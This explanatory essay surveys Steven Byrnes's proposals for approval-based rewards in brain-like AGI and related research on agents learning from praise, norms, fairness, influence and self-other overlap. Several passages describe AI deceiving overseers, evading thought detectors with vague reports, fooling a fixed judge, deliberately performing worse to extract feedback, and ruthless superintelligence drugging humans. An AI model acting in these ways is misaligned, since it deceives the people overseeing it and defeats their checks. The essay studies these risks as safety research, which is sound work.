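It resembles the reward button, but the reward would come from the AI's belief that the person is pleased, not from the word "great!" itself. An AI that bullied someone into saying it would know the person was miserable and get no reward. But if it fooled them into being sincerely pleased, it would get the full reward, unless imagining their reaction to the trick felt bad enough to keep it from trying.

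Programmers would have one advantage over parents, who can't choose whom their teenagers admire. They could use a video classifier to recognise particular people and make the AI care about those people's opinions above anyone else's. Suppose they choose Hugh, who values honesty. They still couldn't choose whether the AI learns to value honesty or just Hugh's approval. The AI would be rewarded whenever Hugh approved, whether or not honesty was involved, so Byrnes expects it to learn to make a good impression on Hugh and to be willing to lie to do so.

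Byrnes has more hope for pride that starts from something the AI already likes. In his example, Bob loves the taste of wine, gets excited when he meets other people who love it, comes to admire them, and ends up proud of being a connoisseur. An AI with a built-in dislike of confusion might similarly come to admire people who think and explain things clearly, and take pride in doing so itself. Byrnes explains his own scruples about honesty this way, and admits that the idea appeals to him partly because it is familiar. He is still unsure how the mechanism works, including whether it would work in an AI that has no emotions of its own.

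He would keep the conversations with real people in any case. The AI is supposed to share its conclusions with them, and he thinks wanting their approval also has good effects, such as respect for democratic fairness.

### Rewarding thoughts without teaching the AI to hide them

This design makes the reward depend on a system that reads the AI's thoughts. The usual objection is that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that the detector misses. Byrnes agrees that this makes it a very bad idea for language models, unless interpretability someday becomes good enough to detect every such thought, which he considers unlikely. But in February 2026 he defended a version for brain-like AGI in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

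His defence requires the AI to store its beliefs and desires separately and update them differently. In a simplified version, the beliefs produce a thought, such as "I tell Hugh that the task succeeded, although it failed", and the desires are a set of weights that turn the thought into a score. The thought-reader influences the reward based on the thought. The reward then changes the weights, so that the AI scores such plans lower. The reward doesn't directly change the beliefs, which the AI corrects by checking its predictions against what happens.

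A language model uses one set of parameters for both jobs, so a reward that depends on the detector can reshape the patterns the detector reads. In the brain-like design, the reward can't do this directly. The AI keeps representing a lie as a lie because this helps it predict what will happen.

The detector could be almost anything. Byrnes says a linear probe would count, and so would a team of researchers who paused the AI after every step, studied its internal state for a week and scored it for scheming from 0 to 10. His argument depends on which parts of the AI the resulting reward can change.

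The design still has a gap, which Byrnes acknowledged in a correction dated 13 February. He considers an AI that already has two deceptive plans, only one of which sets off the detector. For example, it might plan to say outright that the task succeeded, which the detector would catch, or to write a vague report that lets Hugh draw the wrong conclusion, which the detector would miss. If it happens to try the vague report and gets a reward, it will do the same more often. It could also move towards such a plan in small steps, if each step brought a little more reward. Byrnes still thinks this problem is much less hopeless than the one with language models, because the reward can't directly create an evasive plan that the AI doesn't already have.

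One reader suggested that the brain's own thought-reader is robust because people have many other uses for an accurate idea of what others feel. Byrnes replied that a person can keep that accurate idea even if the thought-reader stops detecting it. He believes that many autistic adults find their inborn reactions to other people overwhelming and learned in childhood to direct their attention in ways that avoid triggering them. They still understand when someone is angry with them, but they don't feel the instant jolt that others would.

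Another reader could imagine the brain rewarding itself by reading its own thoughts about moving an object, but doubted that it has such a system for anything as complicated as caring about other people's states of mind. This is a serious objection because Byrnes relies on human compassion to show that the design can work, and his account of the circuit behind compassion is conjecture.

A third suggestion was to apply the reward only to the parts of a language model that hold its desires. The reader who suggested this acknowledged that such parts may not exist and that creating them might make the model less capable.

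### Should the detector keep learning?

Suppose the programmers have labelled thousands of the AI's thoughts as "Zoe is pleased" or "Zoe is not pleased" and trained a detector on them. The AI will keep learning after its release, and the programmers must decide whether the detector should too.

If the detector keeps learning, it needs a source of new labels. They might depend on whether people look and sound pleased, which could work well for years. But the AI might then invent an entertainment that makes people look delighted while their lives fall apart, and the detector would learn from the wrong labels for those people. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

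If the detector stops learning, it keeps responding to the same pattern even as the AI's concepts change. An AI that studied the brain might replace its single concept of pleasure with a dozen finer ones. The old pattern could then fall out of use or come to mean something else.

Byrnes calls this the visceral reaction updating dilemma, and it restates his worry about over-sculpting and under-sculpting an AI's desires. A visceral reaction is the AI's immediate feeling that a thought is good or bad. Choosing when the real Hugh may change the imagined one is a case of the same problem. The dilemma is particularly awkward for the interpretability approach. On Byrnes's account, the brain can keep checking its concept of stress against the real stress in its own body, but a detector that programmers trained on labels has no similar check.

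To help with outdated detectors, a reader of the February essay proposed that the programmers keep a fixed collection of honest and dishonest examples and rebuild the detector from them every time the AI changed. The detector might then keep up with changes in the AI's concepts. But the examples would still reflect the world at the time someone collected them, so they might not settle what counts as honest in a situation nobody had foreseen.

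Byrnes says he kept switching between two plans, rejecting one because its detector kept learning and the other because its detector stopped learning. He began to feel that no solution existed, until he noticed that people would face the same dilemma even if AGI were impossible, because their own technology and ideas keep changing.

He tentatively suggests that the detector should mostly keep learning, as human reactions do. He would also put off the hardest cases by having the AI think about new technologies and advise people before anyone builds them. This is only a partial solution, because thinking alone can change an AI's concepts. He cites Wei Dai's observation that losing faith in God is a milder change of this kind than coming to see the world as microscopic particles, because someone who loses their faith still sees a world of people and objects.

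For the rest, Byrnes would trust the AI to look ahead and protect what it values. This helps only if its values are already good. An AI whose idea of approval was slightly wrong would use the same foresight to protect the mistake.

He also used to associate a detector that stops learning with an AI that isn't ruthless, but he has withdrawn that idea. He now thinks that stopping the learning, by itself, produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness depends on rewarding the right thing, such as the AI's belief that others are happy.

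### No body and no childhood

Byrnes warns that the same drives may not lead to the same behaviour in an AI, which would not have a human body or upbringing.

The body matters most if programmers copy the brain's method, because the brain learns what stress is from its own body under stress. An AI in a data centre has no racing heart, so programmers would have to invent substitute signals. If these differed too much from human ones, the AI might form a concept of its own stress that did not apply well to Zoe.

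Byrnes imagines an AGI that thinks 100 times faster than a person. If someone took ten seconds to read its answer and say "great!", the AI would have had the equivalent of about 17 minutes to think. Real approval would be rare relative to how much the AI thinks, so most of its approval reward might come from imagining what people would think. A child gets corrections from other people far more often for the same amount of thinking.

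If programmers could train a new AGI from scratch quickly and cheaply, as Byrnes assumes in his hypothetical, they could also try many upbringings and compare the results, which no parent can do. But those trials would mainly show how each AI behaved in situations the programmers could stage.

The programmer would also have to choose how strong each drive should be. People are an uncertain guide, because only some of them grow up to care about the truth and about what others want. Byrnes attributes much of the difference to genes that set the strength of inborn drives, and he compares those genes to settings in an AGI's source code. Nobody has a detailed theory of how the settings affect what an adult is like. Byrnes plans to look for one by comparing research on personality with his ideas about social drives.

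### Would developers bother?

Building all this would take time that a company racing its competitors may not want to spend. Byrnes says that most of the groups working towards brain-like AGI dismiss the risk of human extinction or think it is easy to solve. He expects them to use whatever reward function produces the most impressive publication, and thinks they are unlikely to ask for his advice.

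Developers of language models have practical reasons to hold back too. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues for studying such methods, but expects that leading companies would adopt them only for major gains, because they would have to rebuild heavily optimised training systems. The essay calls this fortunate, since it makes careless use less likely. The same rebuilding work would also discourage a company that wanted to use the methods for safety.

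There is some commercial interest in using interpretability to guide training as it happens. Goodfire, an interpretability company, wants to do this. It complains that developers now can't steer a model during training, so they train it, test it, adjust the set-up and start again. Tools built for this might make it easier to try a reward that depends on an AI's thoughts, though customers could just as well use them to make a model better at its job.

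Byrnes does see one advantage in the plan, which is that the idea of an AGI with human-like social instincts is easy to explain and appeals to many people, sometimes including those who want AI to advance as fast as possible. A team that didn't believe in the danger might still agree to build one.

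## Which working systems come closest?

Nobody has built the reward that Byrnes describes, but researchers have been building agents with social features for more than two decades. Some of these agents predict a trainer's praise, some punish whatever their neighbours punish, and some lose reward for getting more than their share. Most play small computer games, and much of the work is older than today's language models.

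### Learning from praise and criticism

Early systems such as Cobot (2001), a program in an online chat room, treated people's reactions as an ordinary reward. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) proposed that the agent learn to predict the reactions instead. They called their framework TAMER, for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement".

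A trainer watches the agent and presses one button for good and another for bad. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how the trainer will react to action a in situation s. If it predicted 0.2 and the trainer gave 1, the error is 0.8 and the prediction goes up. If the trainer does nothing, the prediction stays where it is, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. The agent then follows this rule:

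chosen action = the action a that maximises Ĥ(s, a)

TAMER's rule is almost the same as the one Christiano proposed for Arthur five years later. A TAMER agent doesn't add up future praise, because Knox and Stone assume that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects of each action. An early version learned to play Tetris decently within three games. In two test tasks, people with no programming skill could train agents faster than standard algorithms learned on their own.

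A TAMER agent also keeps acting on its predictions after the trainer has left, which is somewhat like having an imagined audience. But it predicts only the button press and does not model what the trainer feels or has failed to notice. A trainer who praised the robot hand for seeming to grasp an object would teach TAMER to predict praise for that trick.

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual dog in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017). Online participants had to teach the dog to reach a yellow square without crossing green ones. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats). For the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same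 safe but roundabout path.

People praised or blamed the first step of that path depending on what they had come to expect. Those who had seen a bad dog gave it an average of 9.8, those who had seen a passable dog gave it −18.3, and those who had seen a good dog gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues represent this kind of feedback with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q is the reward the agent can expect after taking action a, and V is the reward it can expect from its usual behaviour. Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest path 10. A dog that usually crosses the green squares earns 6 − 0 = +6 for taking the detour. A dog that usually takes the shortest path earns 6 − 10 = −4 for the detour and 10 − 10 = 0 for taking the shortest path again, much as people stop congratulating a colleague for arriving on time.

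The COACH algorithm makes praised actions more likely and criticised ones less likely, but it doesn't try to collect as much praise as possible. This matters for approval reward because an agent that wanted praise for its own sake might learn to disappoint people so that it could improve again. In the example, the agent loses 10 by switching from the shortest path to crossing the green, then gains 6 and 4 as it recovers by way of the detour. It gains nothing overall if the trainer punishes decline as fully as they praise recovery, but it does gain if the trainer is more lenient.

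Some evidence hints that this could happen with real people. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier findings that agents which treat feedback as reward often fall into loops that collect praise without doing the task. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment in which researchers programmed a TAMER agent to perform worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down, which got it more feedback. This shows that the tactic works on people, but not that an agent would discover it.

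COACH also worked on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. One of the researchers taught it five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but failed at the two that combined simpler skills. With TAMER, faint praise also discouraged the behaviour it followed. After many quick rewards for staying still, a single reward lowered the reward TAMER predicted for staying still, and the robot drove off.

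*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH to a harder setting, learning from the raw pixels of Minecraft. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) mentions agents that outperformed their human trainers at a task. According to *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025), many systems that learn from human ratings, the method behind chatbots, have since used ideas from TAMER and COACH. The same paper examines whether a robot's appearance makes people's feedback too positive, which a developer would want to know before building a machine to seek approval.

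### An agent that learns what its community punishes

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes the working system closest to approval reward. Its agents learn which behaviour their group punishes and get a reward for punishing the same behaviour.

In the main game, sixteen agents share a field with 384 places where red, green or blue berries grow. The more of the field one colour occupies, the faster it grows, so the group can eat the most berries if it settles on one colour. Half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. Agents can replant berries in another colour, but this takes time they could spend eating, so each agent does better if others do the replanting.

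An agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to fade to grey once it eats, so a grey agent has probably been living off the others' work. Agents can also zap each other, which freezes the target for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes the target from the game for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points from its score.

The learning goes like this:

1. Whenever an agent could zap a neighbour, the system records what it saw and whether it fired. All the agents receive all the records. Holding fire counts as approval.
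2. Each agent trains its own classifier, Ψ, on these records. Given a picture c, Ψ(c) is the estimated chance that a member of the group would zap. The classifier's error is −log Ψ(c) if the member did zap and −log(1 − Ψ(c)) if it didn't. An estimate of 0.9 therefore has an error of about 0.1 when it is right and 2.3 when it is wrong.
3. When an agent decides what to do, it also receives its classifier's verdict, which is "punish" if Ψ(c) is at least 0.5.
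4. An agent that zaps in line with the verdict gets a bonus α. If it zaps against the verdict, it loses β. If it doesn't zap, it gets nothing either way.
5. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains the agent on its total reward, which is its berries, minus any penalties for being zapped, plus or minus the amount from step 4.
6. After a fixed number of steps, the classifier stops learning, while the agent's behaviour continues to change.

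In the berry game, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4. If an agent meets a grey neighbour with a Ψ of 0.8 and a red one with a Ψ of 0.1, it gains 0.2 for zapping the grey one and loses 0.4 for zapping the red one. It might still zap the red one to get at a berry, because the berry's 1 or 2 points would outweigh the penalty.

The researchers ran the game twenty times and compared these agents with ordinary ones that lacked the bonus. With the bonus, one colour came to cover more than half of the field on average. The group also earned more in total, even after subtracting the penalties from zaps and without counting the bonus itself. The agents also did better in a second game, where apples grow well only if the group concentrates on cleaning up one of two kinds of pollution. They didn't zap each other less in either game, so the gain came from a change in whom they zapped and when.

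Sometimes the group settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. If the agents happened to plant blue early on and zap those who didn't, their classifiers learned this as the rule and everyone enforced it. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to the arbitrariness of human norms, and accept that in some games their agents might settle only on harmful or unfair ones. A reward for agreeing with the group is the same whether the norm is good or bad. Byrnes's proposal has the same weakness unless the AI admires the right people.

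Step 6 was important because when the classifier kept learning throughout, the group's earnings in the pollution game rose sharply and then fell. The researchers suggest that agents may have kept zapping hard workers by accident, which taught the classifiers to recommend it. They also suggest that the classifiers may have forgotten how to judge an offence once agents stopped committing it, which allowed the offence to return.

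This is a small test of whether a detector should keep learning, and here stopping the learning worked better. But nothing new appears in the pollution game, so the experiment doesn't test Byrnes's worry about a detector that stops learning.

Two other variations did less damage. Classifiers still helped when they learned only from the zaps their own agent had witnessed, though less than those with access to every record. Setting both α and β to 0.9 lowered earnings slightly.

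Ψ resembles the short-term predictors in Byrnes's account of the brain. It learns from real punishments and then responds to the mere sight of an offender. The programmers trained Ψ for this one purpose and know where its output is, so they don't have to find a concept among unlabelled numbers.

The main difference is that these agents get a reward for punishing others but not for being well thought of. They resemble Carol scolding a liar, but with no Doris to admire her. They follow the norm themselves only because being zapped lowers their reward, so an agent that could live off the others without turning grey would have no reason to plant anything.

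A programmer could bring the design closer to approval reward by turning the classifier on the agent itself:

extra reward = −κ × Ψ(how the agent looks to others)

The agent would then lose reward for looking like an offender, even when nobody was close enough to zap it, and κ would set the size of the loss. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't try this. It would take some work because their classifier learned from what the punisher sees, so the agent would have to model how it looks from outside, as Byrnes thinks people do when they feel proud or ashamed. Even then, the classifier would respond to the agent's colour and surroundings, not to its intentions.

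### Fairness and influence

Other researchers gave agents a stake in how their neighbours were doing. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from economics in which people dislike both falling behind and getting ahead:

reward = own income − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind)

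The researchers loosely call the α term envy and the β term guilt. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With those values, an agent with 10 apples among four neighbours with 4 each would lose 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 to guilt. An agent with 4 apples among four neighbours with 10 each would lose 5 × 6 = 30 to envy. In the games, the agents compare running totals of recent income, because players seldom pick apples at the same moment.

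In the game Cleanup, apples grow only if someone removes waste from a river, and nobody can pick apples while cleaning. Among five agents with guilt, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group did much better than ordinary agents. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking too many ruins the orchard. One envious agent among five was enough to protect the orchard by fining the others. Each fine took 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from its target, and the group lost a huge number of points to fines.

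Guilt worked only when most of the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit guilty ones. Its benefit also disappeared when the researchers delayed the guilt signal in Cleanup. This supports part of Byrnes's story about saving for a car, which relies on prompt social rewards. In another test, guilty agents pressed a button that gave away some of their own apples, although they gained nothing else from it.

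These agents' reward depends on income, not on anyone's opinion. An agent would be penalized for having more apples than the others even if it had earned them honestly, and would not be penalized for a lie that left everyone with the same number.

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for affecting what others do. After each step, an agent considers what else it could have done and how its neighbour would have reacted. Its bonus for influencing that neighbour is:

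influence = sum over the neighbour's actions b of p(b given what I did) × log [p(b given what I did) / p(b on average)]

Here the average is over every action the agent might have taken. If a neighbour is equally likely on average to go left or right, but 90% likely to go left after the agent's actual action, the influence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the neighbour's probabilities are the same whatever the agent does, the influence is 0.

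In one version, each agent learned its own model of how the others behave and used it to calculate the bonus. Unusually, this reward depends on the agent's own predictions. The table gives the total score of five agents in the two apple games, using the best settings for each method.

| Reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Apples only | 89 | 485 |
| Fairness, from Hughes and colleagues | 275 | 750 |
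| Influence, calculated from the other agents' actual programs | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence, calculated from the agent's own model of others | 392 | 588 |

In a simpler test, one agent was trapped in a box while another could either free it or keep eating. Agents with the influence reward opened the box in 88% of games, while ordinary agents never did, because freeing the trapped agent greatly changes what it does next.

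The agent would also have got a bonus for locking someone in, if that changed their behaviour as much. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could gain influence in uncooperative ways. When their agents could send messages, the agents most influenced by others also tended to earn the most, which suggests that the messages were useful. But the agents met repeatedly, so they would have stopped listening to one that lied. The researchers note that this protection might be missing if agents met only once.

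The researchers also tried something closer to sympathy reward, in which each agent's reward included the apples its neighbours ate. The group's total went up, but some agents got nothing. In Cleanup, they found no successful solution in which every agent had a positive score. A reward based only on the group's total does not penalise an outcome in which one agent always cleans the river.

### Simulated empathy and self-other overlap

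*Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) used agents that had to keep an internal state in balance, much as an animal has to keep itself fed. They shared food reliably with a partner only when the partner's state affected their own. Perceiving the partner's need wasn't enough by itself, but agents that could also perceive it were more selective about when to share.

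This fits Byrnes's view that a concept of someone's distress is not enough by itself. But the simulation gave agents direct access to their partners' internal states, which skips the hardest part of his design. The paper suggests that later agents could infer these states from emotional behaviour.

In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to make agents altruistic through self-imagination and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want. Their brain-inspired research group is led by Yi Zeng at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) models empathy in agents based on active inference, a theory that treats perception and action as ways of reducing surprise. The study was a simulation without human participants,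 so it involved no real human approval.

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues at the company AE Studio trained language models to have similar internal states when processing sentences about themselves and about someone else. They started from the finding that unusually altruistic people show more overlap than others between the brain's responses to their own and other people's experiences, while people with psychopathic traits show less.

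They gave a model pairs of prompts. One asked which room it would suggest to itself if it wanted to steal an item, and the other which room it would suggest to Bob if Bob wanted to steal it. Training then reduced this quantity:

loss = average of (internal state for "yourself" − internal state for "Bob")²

In the test, the model plays a character in a house with Bob, a burglar. The character wants the expensive object for itself and is the only one who knows which room it is in. Bob asks where it is, and pointing him to the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The researchers trained each model five times and tested every version on 250 variations of the story.

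| Model | Deceptive answers before | When asked to be honest | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma, 27 billion | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

The models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. When asked where Bob would think an object was, the two smaller models answered correctly every time and the largest did so 95.2% of the time. Scores on a general ability test barely changed for Mistral and fell slightly for the others.

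The effect carried over well in the two larger models but poorly in Mistral, the smallest. In a treasure hunt that also gave the models an incentive to mislead Bob, the larger models stopped deceiving him altogether, while Mistral still did so 99.7% of the time. In an escape room, Mistral's rate fell only from 98.8% to 59.2%.

The models may have learned to answer Bob as they would answer themselves, which is a simpler explanation than honesty and would produce the true answer in all of these stories. Carauleanu and colleagues also report less deception in a small game where one agent could lure another into a trap, which is some evidence that the result isn't just a quirk of wording. Neither test shows that Bob's opinion of the models affects their answers, and a person who wanted to be admired might still lie to a burglar.

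### Which parts of approval reward are still missing?

The table compares the systems on four features. "Imagined approval" means the agent responds to an opinion that nobody is expressing at that moment. "Own thoughts" means the training signal depends on something inside the agent as well as on its behavior.

| System | Real approval | Imagined approval | Own thoughts | Tested when no one can check |
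|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | Yes | Partly: it predicts button presses | No | No |
| COACH | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agents that learn to punish | Partly: other agents zap them | Partly: they predict disapproval, but only of others | Partly: their own predictions of punishment | No |
| Fairness reward | No | No | No | No |
| Influence reward | No | No | Partly: predictions of others' actions, in one version | No |
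| Coupled internal states | No | No | No | No |
| Self-other overlap | No | No | Yes, during training | Partly: Bob can't see into the rooms |

None of these systems has a full "yes" for imagined approval, and none combines it with a reward that depends on the agent's plans. The last column is also almost empty, although it matters most for Byrnes's claim about pride. Even the story about Bob tests only whether he can check the answer, and it involves no approval to gain or lose.

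The berry game would be an easy place to start. Researchers could add the penalty for imagined disapproval, then sometimes let agents eat without turning grey. If the agents stopped planting whenever their colour wouldn't reveal it, they would have learned only to avoid being caught.

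## Have language models picked up approval-like motives from people?

Unlike the agents in those games, a language model starts by learning to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. Much of that writing is about people who take pride in their work, apologise, or keep a promise they could have broken without anyone knowing. A model that predicts such text well has to represent those motives somehow. If it then writes the way it predicts, it may also act on them, even if nobody designed a reward for them.

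Byrnes accepts that the models behave, at least to some extent, as if they had approval reward. Pessimists argue that this behaviour is fake, brittle or unstable, and that it will break down as the models become more powerful. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes answers "Beats me" on whether they are right, since he doesn't expect language models to become AGI. He worries about AI that gets its abilities from reinforcement learning, and he expects such AI to lack approval reward by default.

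Behaving as if one had approval reward is different from having it. On Byrnes's account, a person's reward function keeps responding to their thoughts for life, so it reinforces their pride in honesty every day. A language model would have copied the habits that such a reward produces, but it may have nothing inside it that reinforces them. This lack of reinforcement would matter a great deal for a model that keeps learning after its release, but little for one that never changes.

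### What imitation passes on

Byrnes thinks that language models can imitate in a way people can't. A model that has predicted the next word can output that word directly. A person who predicts what a friend is about to say is predicting a sound, but speaking requires commands to the larynx, and there is no simple way to convert one into the other. So people must have some motive to copy a friend, while a model can copy the behaviour without the motive.

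A model can copy bad behaviour just as easily. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for hostile and lovesick messages to users. A commenter on Byrnes's August 2026 essay *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* accepted that imitating people at their worst might explain the general type of misbehaviour, but didn't think it explained why Sydney in particular was so extreme.

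Human writing contains plenty of spite, flattery and scheming as well as scruples. Any model that has learned about pride from it has also learned how people without pride behave, so the model's behavior depends a lot on which of these characters its later training brings out.

### Why Byrnes expects ruthlessness anyway

In February 2026 Byrnes published *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, written as a conversation with an imaginary optimist. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Byrnes uses "ruthless sociopath" to mean an AI that will lie, cheat and steal whenever this benefits it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies. The optimist points out that hardly any of the minds we know, human or artificial, are like that.

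Byrnes starts his answer with what the AI is supposed to be able to do, such as found and run innovative companies for years without help. An AI that chose its actions at random would never manage this, so something must explain how it finds actions that work. He thinks only two explanations hold up in practice.

One is consequentialism, where the AI has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. Reinforcement learning and planning programs work this way. Byrnes argues that they turn even a harmless aim into a ruthless one. For example, "It's good if the human is happy" becomes "maximise the probability that the human is happy", which forcibly drugging the human would achieve.

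The other is imitation, where the AI does what a skilled person would do. Byrnes believes that today's language models get their abilities almost entirely this way, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate aren't. He told one commenter that they seem basically safe overall, with a negligible risk of causing human extinction.

But he doesn't think imitation can lead to superintelligence. He expects language models to keep relying on imitation and some other kind of AI to eventually overtake them. The alternative is that someone modifies language models to draw fully on consequentialism. In both cases, he expects the resulting AI to be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

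One commenter asked how Byrnes knew there were only two explanations. He conceded that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but he doubts it leads to superintelligence and says he would probably have heard of any other promising approach. That is a reasonable guess about the field, but it can't rule out mixtures. By his own account, people are a mixture, since they plan for results and yet most have scruples.

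Another commenter pointed out that developers now use much more reinforcement learning, so evidence from older models may not hold for long. Byrnes hadn't changed his mind by July 2026, when he published the essay *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. He distinguishes between how much computing power goes into reinforcement learning and how much it influences the result. A company could use most of its computing power for reinforcement learning and still have a model whose behaviour comes mainly from human text.

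He also named three results that would puzzle him if the models in question turned out not to be psychopathic:

- A company skips the training on human text altogether and uses only reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, starting from a random network. This would definitely confuse him.
- A company uses so much reinforcement learning that the model's written reasoning is no longer recognisable in any language. This would probably confuse him.
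- Reinforcement learning produces answers that the original model would essentially never have given, however cleverly someone sampled from it. This would maybe confuse him.

He adds that being confused is weaker than changing his mind. Still, the list gives some empirical content to a dispute that mostly lacks it. The first experiment would be the most informative, but companies have little commercial reason to discard the human text.

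### Millions of models in a sealed box

One commenter objected that a perfect imitator of people would invent things, because people do. For example, people invented writing when there was no writing to learn from.

Byrnes responded with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are left in a sealed box, with a virtual world inside, for the equivalent of thousands of years. He thinks it would be impossible for language models as we know them to develop new sciences and industries that build on one another, as people have since 30,000 BC.

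His reason is that a model can imitate Joe before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the process by which he learned it. From the diaries of a thousand students, a model would learn the subject and all the usual misunderstandings, but not how to make sense of a field that nobody has invented yet.

Byrnes thinks the models would have to keep changing their own weights, the numbers that store what they have learned, rather than just write everything down. He compares relying on notes to having a series of clever adults invent linear algebra when none of them has seen any of it, and each gets one hour and can leave notes for the next. However good the notes were, nobody would have time to absorb the concepts well enough to add to them.

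The models would then need a way to choose which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right to them, Byrnes expects their errors would build up until the result was nonsense. If they kept whatever worked, they would be learning from results, and human writing would influence them less with every round.

For example, suppose each round of learning replaces 5% of whatever shapes the model's behaviour. After n rounds, the share that still comes from human writing is:

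0.95ⁿ

This is about 49% after 14 rounds and 1% after 90. The numbers are invented, and influences in a real network don't add up so neatly, but the example illustrates why Byrnes isn't reassured by how pleasant the models are at the start.

Byrnes assumes that people are already trying to train models on the models' own best thinking, so we will find out how far it gets. He grants that if it did lead to superintelligence, the result might be better than what he expects. One commenter replied that the errors might not accumulate, because a model trained on its predecessor's best thinking might also be better at noticing its predecessor's mistakes, and could become steadily more reasonable.

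His claim is about opening new fields without any human input, so even outstanding results on problems that people have set wouldn't refute it. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to how models will behave in the next few years, while people still give them tasks and read the answers.

### Could character training keep up?

Character training means training a model to have a chosen personality and set of values. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. Their method starts from a written description of the character, called a constitution, and trains the model on answers that follow it and on text in which the model reflects on its own character.

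Researchers gave three open models eleven different characters. These characters held up better against prompts designed to break them than characters created by instructions alone or by steering the model's internal states. Scores on common ability tests hardly changed. One of the eleven characters was deeply caring and another was malevolent, so the method can produce good or bad characters, just as agents in the berry game enforced whatever norm they happened to settle on.

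In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude that relies more on explaining reasons than on listing rules. In it, Anthropic writes that it doesn't want Claude's sense of security to depend on approval. The company hopes Claude will act well because of its own values, which from the outside looks roughly like pride. The constitution can't show whether training on such a document produces that character.

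In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, one commenter thought it more than 50% likely that character training, repeated as a model keeps learning, would be enough to keep AI nice. The commenter reasoned that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values. The commenter added that people set goals that fit their values, get better at pursuing them, and usually notice when the results diverge from what they cared about.

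In the toy calculation, suppose a fifth of each round's new influence comes from character training. The share that comes from human writing or character training is then:

0.95ⁿ + 0.2 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ)

This never falls below 20%. So character training can keep a foothold in principle, if it goes on doing what it does today.

Byrnes argues that the further a model drifts from what it learned from people, the less reason there is to expect character training to work. The method works, he says, because in human writing the words "I will be honest" usually come before honest behaviour. If everyone who had ever written those words had lied immediately afterwards, training a model on a constitution containing that promise would make it lie.

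A developer could keep an old copy of the model as a judge and reward the new model for behavior the old copy rates highly. Byrnes thinks a powerful learner would find ways to fool a judge that never changes. If the developer limited the training enough to prevent this, the training would eventually be too weak to correct the model.

This last argument leaves out a middle course, in which developers could update the judge in small steps and check each new judge against the previous one. The critic in an earlier dispute wanted something similar, with each trustworthy AI helping to oversee a slightly more capable successor. Small errors could still accumulate. Developers can measure how fast that happens, but neither side in the exchange had any measurements.

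### Would similar pressures produce similar scruples?

Some of Byrnes's readers thought he gives one special brain circuit too much credit. One argued that our ancestors did better if they seemed like good allies, that this pressure made most people decent, and that similar pressure on AI would probably work without copying the brain. The reader added that someone who only pretended to care about their friends would fail badly in the long run, because other people would notice and keeping up the pretense is hard work. Developers should find it even easier to catch an AI pretending, since they can watch everything it does and test it in invented situations.

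Byrnes replied that keeping up two stories is easy, and that people do it whenever they discuss a television character and then the actor. He thinks lying tires people because it is emotionally draining, which wouldn't be a problem for an AI without human feelings. He also argued that a scheming AI can do anything an honest AI does to earn reward. So if the overseers can't read the AI's thoughts, training should at best favour honesty and scheming equally.

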